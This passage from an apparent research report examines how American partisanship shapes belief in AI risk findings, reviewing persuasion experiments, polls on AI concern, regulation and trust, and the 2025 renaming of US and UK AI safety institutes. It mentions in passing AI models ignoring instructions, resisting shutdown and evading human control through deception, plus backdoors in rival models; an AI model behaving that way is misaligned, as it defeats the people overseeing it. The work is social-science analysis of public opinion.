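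In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock draws on many such experiments to argue that opposed groups usually move in the same direction by similar, small amounts. Suppose that 70 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans believe that AI models sometimes ignore instructions, and that a new finding raises both figures by 5 points. The gap stays at 20 points, so a pollster who looked only at the gap would think that the finding had persuaded nobody.

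People can also accept a correction without changing opinions that seem to depend on it. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, found that Donald Trump's supporters accepted corrections of his claims about crime and unemployment but thought no worse of him. An AI company's admirers could likewise accept a bad test result and think no worse of the company.

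### When a party leader disagrees

In most of these experiments, people read a message without hearing their own party's leader contradict it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested messages with and without that contradiction in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They used 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. They varied whether people read a message and whether they learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

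To illustrate what they were testing, suppose a message raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. If people weigh the two separately, support among those who hear both falls by 2 points. If the leader's opposition makes them disregard the message, it falls by 6.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that leaders' positions affected opinion but did not noticeably weaken the messages' effect. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand says partisans treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and combined them. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reran the analysis with further checks in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and reached the same result. Public opinion can therefore move away from the evidence after a leader speaks, even though the evidence is still persuading people.

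The students in Cohen's study, by contrast, followed their party no matter how generous the welfare plan was. The two results may be compatible, since Cohen tested committed partisans on an unfamiliar plan, while Tappin, Berinsky and Rand gave explicit arguments to a wider public. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* cites several other studies in which people changed their positions to match their party's politicians, but it also notes evidence that cues sometimes have little effect.

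The 2023 experiment presented leaders' positions without the supporting arguments that friendly media would normally supply. It also left out attacks on the people who produced the evidence, which a politician who disliked a finding about AI would probably make. Like Cohen's experiment, it measured support for policies rather than belief in facts.

### Answers given to cheer for one's side

Some people who seem to reject a fact may know that it is true. Partisans face no consequences for a wrong survey answer, so they can use their answers to support their side. Researchers have tested this by paying people to answer accurately.

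Khanna and Sood (2018), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, asked people to work out what a set of numbers showed, much as Kahan had, and offered some of them a small payment for an accurate answer. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina point out in *Effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* that people learned of the payment only after seeing the numbers. The payment should therefore have mainly affected what people reported, not what they had learned. Some of the apparent bias disappeared when people were paid, which means that some unpaid participants had understood the unwelcome result but reported a different one.

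Paying people to report unwelcome facts accurately also made them more biased in judging whether the data were credible. Similarly, a person might correctly report that a model ignored 8 instructions in 100 and then decide that the tester was incompetent.

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Paying for correct answers reduced partisan bias moderately, by about 30 per cent, mainly because people became more likely to believe true headlines that favoured the other party.

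A smaller party gap when respondents are paid does not prove that they had been lying, because payment may also make them think harder or give the answer they expect the researchers to want. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) instead removed features of commercial surveys that encourage guessing, and party gaps in political knowledge shrank by roughly 40 per cent. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) had attributed the inflated gaps to people who knew the right answer and deliberately marked the wrong one. Shen and colleagues dispute this and attribute more of the inflation to guesses by people who do not know the answer.

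### How climate change became a party issue

A survey experiment usually lasts minutes, while an issue can take years to become partisan. Climate change is the most studied American example. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised while running for president to act against the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate treaty. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set limits for the United States without binding developing countries such as China.

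That autumn Bill Clinton's Democratic administration campaigned for a new agreement, which became the Kyoto Protocol. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. National opinion hardly changed, but the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. In Gallup polls from 1997, about half of each party said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

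A common explanation is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spread doubt about climate science, and Republican politicians repeated it. Merkley and Stecula argue in *Party Cues in the News* (2021) that Republican voters were also reacting against Democratic leaders. They analysed years of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians' messages on climate were more common and more consistent than Republican ones. Changes in the Democratic messages tended to come before changes in Republican opinion. If they are right, voters can learn to reject a finding by seeing opponents champion it, before their own leaders have agreed on a position.

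The order of events in news coverage and polls is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. A treaty negotiation can prompt Democratic speeches and also make Republicans worry about energy prices, and solution aversion would then explain part of the change. Both accounts can be true, since people who already associated the issue with Al Gore would be more receptive to organized doubt.

The comparison with AI holds in some respects. Few people can check either kind of evidence for themselves, and the obvious remedies for both problems include regulating business, which Republicans tend to like less than Democrats do. Opponents of American limits can point to China in both cases. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a prominent Democrat who made AI safety a personal cause might put Republican voters off it, however good the evidence was.

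The comparison with climate science fails in other respects. Scientists in many countries have measured the climate independently for decades, using instruments that no oil company controls. AI developers control access to their own models, and few people may still use a tested model a year later. Experts also disagree more about the worst dangers of AI than about whether humans are warming the planet. A person who doubts a particular AI finding may therefore have better reasons than someone who doubts the basic science of climate change.

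Oil companies spent years casting public doubt on the harm their products did, while the heads of leading AI companies have warned about the harm their own products could do. Whether these warnings make the evidence more convincing depends on what listeners think the companies stand to gain from them.

### Experiments closer to AI

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how attacking a chatbot's credibility affects its ability to persuade. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief in three exchanges with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

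Before the conversation, one group saw only a waiting screen and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning and facts about the politics of Sam Altman, who heads ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. This group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

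| What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 |
| Warning about training data and Altman's politics | 0.86 |

The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40), and the share of people who gave up the belief altogether fell from 34 to 22 per cent. The general caution made almost no difference, so the effect came from the suggestion that ChatGPT favoured the other side. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their reactions.

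People who read the strongest warning wrote and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as a sign of motivated reasoning. Other details fit distrust at least as well. If people were defending their group, one would expect the warning to affect strong partisans and those especially hostile to the other party more, but it had no significantly greater effect on them. It also had an effect whether or not the belief matched their own party's position. Being told that a source learned from slanted material is a reason to trust it less. In the trust model, a fall in trust from 90 to 79 per cent would weaken the effect of a single report by the same 28 per cent.

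The conversations were about economics, so the figure is not an estimate of how people would treat evidence about AI risk. It is most relevant to people who ask a chatbot whether AI is dangerous. Most people in the group that saw only the waiting screen did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics, and the effect could change if those opinions become stronger.

Government testers face a related problem. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, studied trust in the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had defended spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden. The EPA relied on the same scientific evidence each time, so the researchers could truthfully attribute identical arguments to either administration. The design is close to an ideal swap test, although all 5,566 participants were Democrats.

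When the arguments came from Biden's EPA, 28.6 per cent of participants wanted spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1 per cent when they came from Trump's. The Trump group also trusted the agency's scientific evaluation less. The reaction was just as strong when the text said "the relevant regulatory agency" instead of naming the EPA, which suggests that participants were responding more to the president than to the EPA's reputation.

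The distrust affected participants' donations but not how much they valued orange juice. When they could share a one-dollar bonus with a non-profit group that opposed the spraying, those in the Trump group gave 39.4 per cent of the money, compared with 34.3 per cent in the Biden group. In a follow-up survey that the researchers presented as unrelated, people in the Trump group valued an $8 voucher for orange juice at $1.69 on average and those in the Biden group at $1.61, a difference that was not significant.

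CAISI may meet the same reaction, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and has published test results alongside a statement from the Secretary of Commerce. Keeping politicians out of a press release might not prevent this. Burnitt and colleagues examined American television news from 2009 to 2024 and found that 37 per cent of mentions of an agency's regulation were accompanied by the name of a presidential administration within the same 15 seconds.

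During the 2024 election campaign, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*) tested whether partisans discount bad news about their own side. They told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents about deceptive uses of AI by one party's candidates. Partisans who read about their own party were more likely to say that it had broken campaign norms, so they had not simply dismissed the news, but they rated the party as favourably as before. Independents and supporters of the other party did not lower their ratings either, so loyalty can't fully explain the result.

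The news made Democrats more likely to support an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI systems, whichever party had been deceptive. Before reading anything, 39 per cent of Republicans supported a halt, compared with 28 per cent of Democrats. Those figures are from June 2024 and are weak evidence of the parties' views now.

### How much of the resistance is real

Nobody has yet separated loyalty, distrust and insincere answers in a single experiment on AI risk. The percentages from these studies measure different things, so they can't be added up, but they can give a rough sense of scale. Suppose a poll finds a 20-point gap between the parties in belief in some AI danger. If better questions or paying respondents shrank the gap by 30 to 40 per cent, as they did on older topics, 12 to 14 points would remain. The other 6 to 8 points would include guesses and careless answers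 as well as deliberate cheering for a party.

Distrust probably accounts for a good part of what remains. Linking a source to the other party reduced its influence by about a quarter in both the chatbot and the citrus experiments, even though one measured changes in belief and the other support for a policy. The chatbot kept most of its influence despite a direct attack on its neutrality. But these were single encounters, and a campaign that attacked AI testers every week for a year could reduce their influence more.

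Loyalty seems to have a smaller effect than Kahan's early result implied, but it probably still has some. Stagnaro and colleagues still found a political bias after accounting for earlier beliefs, and most of the bias in Rathje and colleagues' experiments remained when people had money at stake. Resistance may also show up less in whether people accept a fact than in what they do next, such as doubting the data or continuing to support the politician responsible. Asking people only whether they believe an AI test result would miss that kind of resistance.

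## How far AI risk divides American parties

Ordinary Democrats and Republicans largely agree that AI is worrying and that the government should regulate it more. They differ more over whom they trust to build and regulate it, and members of Congress seem more divided than voters. Worry, views on regulation and trust are separate, though news reports often merge them into a single partisan divide. One person can worry about AI, oppose new laws, admire OpenAI and distrust the Commerce Department. A person's worry affects whether a safety finding seems plausible to them, their views on regulation affect whether they welcome the likely remedy, and their trust affects whether they find the source credible.

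### Concern about AI

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. Since 2021, the non-partisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 31 per cent of Democrats said they were more concerned, and the Republican figure was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew (2025). The gap has since closed, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) describe in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the figures for the whole country.

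| More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% |

Concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats, so the national figure hardly moved. It was 52 per cent again in June 2026.

Other questions suggest that Democrats have become the more worried party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too quickly. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that in February and March 2026, 50 per cent of employed Democrats but only 32 per cent of employed Republicans worried about losing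 work to AI. Neither survey used Pew's question, and a person can think AI is moving too fast while being as excited as concerned about it, so these gaps do not show how far opinion has moved since June 2025.

The parties agree more closely about losing control of AI, the danger most relevant to AI safety. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in each party. The parties were further apart on limiting environmental harm and on competing with other countries. A finding that a model resisted shutdown therefore concerns something both parties already care about, while a finding about AI's electricity use would probably divide them sooner.

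Concern about AI still doesn't reliably predict whether people believe a particular test result. Someone worried mainly about unemployment may never have thought about whether AI models obey instructions, and could doubt the invented 8-in-100 result as readily as an AI enthusiast would.

### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the gap between them depends heavily on the question asked. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports views on a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Navigator Research asked about regulation in general in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as did a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Most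 U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports more results from that poll, including views on limiting data centre construction, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

| What people supported | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 88% | 79% | 9 |
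| More regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| The view that the government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 |

The off switch is a specific safety feature, and people can support it without thinking about which agency would enforce it. Data centres are also part of older disputes about the environment and energy, and Trump has publicly backed building them. Annenberg asked what the government had done so far, which some Republicans may have taken as a question about Trump's performance. These differences could explain much of why the gap between the parties varies.

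Question wording can also shrink the measured gap between the parties. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that tends to raise agreement. When support approaches 90 per cent in both parties, the gap between them can only be small.

Overall support for AI regulation has grown. Navigator Research found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. Fear of AI does not fully explain that support. In the Annenberg survey, 43 per cent of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive still thought the government had done too little. Someone can be hopeful about AI and still accept evidence of its dangers as a reason for rules.

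### Trust in companies and regulators

Party gaps in trust have reversed. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, under President Biden, and February 2026, under President Trump.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
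| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |

The national figure for distrust of companies was 59 per cent in both years, so the average again hid opposite shifts in the two parties. In November 2025, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) found a wider gap between the parties on safety specifically, with 78 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans distrusting AI companies to give it enough priority.

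Some AI companies have become more associated with a party than others. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in the Axios Harris survey of May 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was only 1 point. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Either few people had heard about the dispute or it had not led them to associate Anthropic with a party.

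Even as Democrats grow more distrustful of companies, they may still believe a company that admits a danger, because the admission goes against its own interest. They would have less reason to believe a company's reassuring test results.

The reversal on government is larger. Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government as a regulator in 2024, and Democrats were 13 points more likely to do so in 2026. This reversal followed a change of president and resembles the result of the citrus experiment, in which Democrats trusted the same agency's science less under Trump. Part of the change may be well founded, because administrations differ in how strictly they intend to regulate. A Democrat who wants strict rules, for example, has reason to expect fewer of them from Trump.

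The parties also differ in which governments they trust to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The figures for the European Union were about 33 and 54 per cent, so Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country. Majorities of both parties distrusted China. If these attitudes extend to test results, Democrats may find a European evaluation of an AI model more convincing than one from CAISI, and Republicans may find it less convincing.

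Many Democrats want the government to do more even though they doubt it will do the job well. They may be hoping for a different administration or a different kind of regulator. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI, and MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to do it. Such answers are easy to give about a body that does not exist yet and so has no record to criticise. When Fox News offered voters a choice of existing institutions in December 2025, they split between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26) and Congress (24), and 11 per cent chose the president.

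### Which party people trust on AI

Polls differ on which party Americans prefer to handle AI, largely because they give respondents different answer options. The Greek Courier (2026) reproduces results from an NBC News poll, and Fox News (2026) published its own poll a month later.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither | Both about the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% |
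| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | | |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | 39% | Nearly 20% |

In the Fox News poll, all but 3 per cent of respondents chose one of the two parties, and 84 per cent of Republicans chose their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats chose their own party, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party said that neither could do a good job. Much of the loyalty in the Fox News poll was therefore probably weak, because many people chose their own party only when they had to.

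Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage on 22 September 2026, two days before the AP-NORC interviews began. AP-NORC found a 2-point difference, which is too small to count as a lead.

Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled AI regulation and seven other issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy, but it was far larger than the 5-point gap on the off switch. Mentioning Trump and Harris brings out a party division that barely appears when people are asked only about a safety measure.

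### Voters and politicians

Members of Congress are more clearly divided by party. Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, gathered public statements and bills on AI from 256 members and classed each as critical, positive or mixed. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of either group took the opposite side.

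Mathur calls the method subjective. When members could check their classification, staff for a number of Democrats objected that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved about a dozen members out of that group. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive. The result partly reflects how politicians wish to appear. It also measures attitudes to AI in general, and a member who welcomes new data centres may still want strict tests for frontier models.

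The division in Congress is recent. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats unanimously supported 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach had set this cooperation back. Republicans told Mathur that Democratic regulation would stifle innovation or that the country had to keep up with China. The parties still cooperate on some measures, including a law against non-consensual intimate images that the House passed 409 to 2. In summer 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected a proposal from House Republicans to block most state and local AI regulation for ten years.

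Voters may follow politicians in dividing more clearly by party, as Fiorina says they did on abortion, but this has not happened much on AI. In October 2026, 61 per cent of Republican voters wanted stricter AI regulation, although most of their representatives preferred light regulation.

Some Republicans also break with their leaders. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has forcefully criticised AI. Steve Bannon, a populist ally of Trump, has called for federal action, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, or at all.

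Trump's most committed supporters appear less worried about AI safety than his other voters, even though one of the loudest populist critics comes from their own wing. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) separates Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who do not. When asked to choose between safety and beating China, 54 per cent of the non-MAGA group put safety first, while MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 per cent on each side. Fifty-five per cent of MAGA voters said the administration had done enough to keep the United States ahead in AI, compared with 43 per cent of non-MAGA Trump voters.

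Democratic politicians have not fully taken up the opposite cause. Mathur found them wary of appearing anti-AI, and an expert at the Brookings Institution pointed to the industry's campaign spending. Their hesitation may make AI risk slower to become a partisan issue if Republican voters react against causes that Democratic leaders champion, as Merkley and Stecula argue they did with climate change.

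### What turns AI into a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues explain how an issue that starts out nonpartisan can become partisan. Each of their four triggers connects AI to something the parties already disagree about.

| Trigger | Less likely to divide the parties | More likely to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| How people define the problem | AI as a new problem | AI as part of an old dispute, such as race and policing |
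| Which policy tool they propose | A task force | A robot tax that funds a universal basic income |
| Who takes part | Academics whom both parties find credible | Civil rights groups or technology executives |
| Which policy area it falls into | Planning for natural disasters | Criminal justice |

The triggers can work together. Suppose researchers find that an AI system used by employers rejects qualified applicants at random. If they present this to a committee on product standards as a software fault, they revive few old disputes. If a civil rights group presents it as discrimination and asks for new powers to sue employers, all four triggers change at once. The fault is the same, but in the second case legislators have more reasons to respond as Democrats or Republicans.

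Advocates can choose the policy area where their proposal will meet least resistance, as the Idaho campaigners did when they avoided criminal justice. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early cooperation to a lack of settled positions and coalitions, and to legislators' deference to non-partisan experts. They think there is now less opportunity for such cooperation because lobbying has become better organised and proposals have moved from broad principles to stronger rules.

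The polls partly fit this account. The parties agree on human control but divide over data centres, which are part of an established argument about energy and the environment. Stakeholders may also matter, since OpenAI's reputation differs by 12 points between the parties, and they may now differ in how much they trust a finding it publishes. But these polls do not compare versions of the same proposal, so they cannot show that a trigger caused the gap.

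In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The respondents resembled state legislators as a whole, apart from a slightly higher share of Republicans, but people who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than those who do not. With only about 65 legislators from each party, a difference of up to about 17 percentage points on a yes-or-no question could arise by chance, so the survey could easily have missed a real but moderate party gap.

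The case studies covered four debates over regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and colleagues chose regulation because it is a harder test of cooperation than creating a task force. The survey and the laws date from before most people had used a chatbot, so they are better evidence of how AI stayed out of partisan conflict at first than of where the parties stand now.

### When politicians talk about AI

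A large experiment suggests that political argument about AI need not divide people. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read one of three fictitious political speeches about the economic effects of AI and automation, or none. The optimistic speech promised jobs and support for innovation, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two.

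Among people who read no speech, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Battiston and colleagues also invited people to sign one of three Change.org petitions, which they had written to match the speeches. In the group that read no speech, 45 per cent were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered willingness by about 3 points. Around 3 per cent of all participants actually signed, and about half of them chose the balanced petition.

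The pessimistic and optimistic speeches also brought people's views of the technology closer together, since each had more influence on people who had started with the opposite view. This may be partly because people who already agreed with a speech had less room to move. Support for the more extreme petitions also fell. Battiston and colleagues suggest this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject, because parties look for issues that mobilise supporters.

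This conclusion seems to conflict with that of Jacobson and colleagues, who see AI becoming more partisan. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, went further, telling Axios that "cultural fault lines are quickly being drawn". But the speeches in the experiment came from no real politician or party, and the source matters most for political coding. The experiment shows that people can hear a political argument about AI and jobs without polarizing. They might react differently if they knew that Trump or Harris had made it.

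The parties' positions have also changed since late 2024. Battiston and colleagues started from the observation that parties had taken no strong positions on AI, which is no longer true of Congress. They also did not test claims about loss of control, and people may find such warnings harder to judge than predictions about jobs. Their result gives reason to doubt that partisan conflict is inevitable, but it is weak evidence about what happens once party leaders disagree openly.

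### A test of Trump's influence

In September 2026, Trump dismissed fears about AI and opposed slowing its development. The available polls show no clear fall in Republican support for safety measures afterwards, though a fall would be expected if Republicans took their views on AI from him.

| When | What Republicans supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | The view that the government had done too little to regulate AI | 53% |
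| May 2026 | Protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation | 77% |
| 15–16 September 2026 | Safety ahead of innovation | 73% |
| 30 September–5 October 2026 | Stricter regulation | 61% |

The first figure comes from Annenberg and the last from Reuters/Ipsos. Fox News asked the May question. The September figure comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of results that covers 1,007 likely voters and names neither a pollster nor a sponsor. *Trump and AI* describes its sample in much the same way as the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which reports on a June survey, so the same firm may have run both. Some readers would trust the September result less if an advocacy group had paid for it, but they cannot tell whether one did.

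The May and mid-September polls are the closest match, and the share fell by 4 points between them. The June survey included 339 Republicans, and if the other two polls had about as many, chance alone could produce a difference of 6 or 7 points. The questions also differed, because "protecting the public" covers more than safety. Comparing the questions about regulation shows a rise of 8 points instead, but Annenberg asked people to judge the government's record, while Reuters/Ipsos asked what they wanted the government to do.

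Timing is another difficulty. A remark can take days or weeks to reach people who do not follow politics closely, so a survey from the middle of the same month cannot be cleanly classed as before or after it. Many Republicans in the September survey knew little of Trump's position, so they could hardly have been taking a cue from it. Asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42 per cent said innovation, 28 per cent said safety and 30 per cent were unsure. Republicans' general support for Trump did not fully carry over to AI either, since 77 per cent approved of his work as president but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI.

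Trump's signals were also mixed. In May, 750 Republican voters in ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) read that he was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems before release, and 77 per cent supported it. His name may have raised support, but every respondent saw it, so the poll cannot show how many would have supported the plan without it. Around the end of September 2026, Trump announced that several AI developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. A Republican who heard both the dismissal and the announcement could reasonably have concluded either that Trump thought the risks were under control or that he took them seriously after all.

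At the same time, voters were hearing AI company leaders call for a slowdown, and reports of malfunctioning AI agents and of break-ins at companies had raised alarm. Trump could have lowered Republican support by 5 points while this news raised it by 5, and the polls would have shown no change. When Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested leaders' positions and arguments together, they found that each had a separate effect.

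Support among Republicans can also change because different people call themselves Republicans. Suppose that 61 out of 100 Republicans want stricter rules, and 10 of those 61 leave the party because they are annoyed at Trump. Support among the remaining Republicans drops to 51 out of 90, or about 57 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

In a stronger test, researchers would interview the same people before and after a speech and keep them in their original party groups. An even better test would show Trump's position to a randomly chosen group of Republicans and not to others. It would also include a question about whether AI models sometimes ignore instructions, because every question in the table is about policy and priorities.

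## From “AI safety” to “AI security” in Washington and London

In 2025, American and British officials removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes and described more of the institutes' work as security. A president's position on AI safety is easy for voters to miss but clearer to scientists and companies that work with the government, because officials choose institutes' names, the skills that research agreements mention and the risks to test for.

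Under Biden, US officials already treated safety, security and innovation as reasons for the same tests of AI models. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) quoted Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director: "Safety is essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation." In November 2024, the institute formed a group with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health to test AI models for dangers to national security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed stopping adversaries from misusing American innovation as one of the group's aims.

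### How the words changed in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A second order that month required his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). The review put the future of the AI Safety Institute in doubt, because the Commerce Department had created it to help carry out Biden's order.

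According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted Congress to make the institute permanent. J.D. Vance, the incoming vice president, had told a Senate hearing that over-regulation would help only established technology companies. A politician can make this regulatory capture argument without disputing any finding about AI.

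In February Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI development, and that Britain did not sign either. Days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

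*AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) describes new instructions from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, to scientists who worked with it. The instructions removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected and asked for work on "reducing ideological bias". EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* adds that NIST dropped tools for labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. Both accounts rely on reporting by the magazine WIRED.

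The word "bias" therefore stayed, but its meaning changed. The old agreement encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in what models produce, a concern that many Republicans associate with the left. The new one reflected a complaint about political slant that Republicans make more often. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, noted that the change raised questions about how NIST would evaluate AI, since the agency had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

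On 3 June the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. America's AI Action Plan followed in July. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. Under the plan, NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks.

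### The old and new mandates

Biden's order singled out AI models that could make it easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The table compares that order and the old institute's work with the duties in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

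| Subject | Before 2025 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for testing before and after release | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons | Included | Included, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Included | Not named |
| Evasion of human control | Named in Biden's order | Not named |
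| Rivals' AI | Stopping rivals from misusing American AI | Testing rivals' models for capability, backdoors and foreign influence, and tracking who adopts them |
| Discrimination and synthetic content | Included in research agreements | Not named |
| Relations abroad | Meetings of an international network of AI safety institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |

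CAISI's mandate still covers cyber, biological and chemical risks. It now also covers foreign influence through rivals' AI, such as a Chinese model that repeats government propaganda. It no longer covers synthetic content or discrimination, so a finding that a hiring system rejects qualified women falls outside the mandate.

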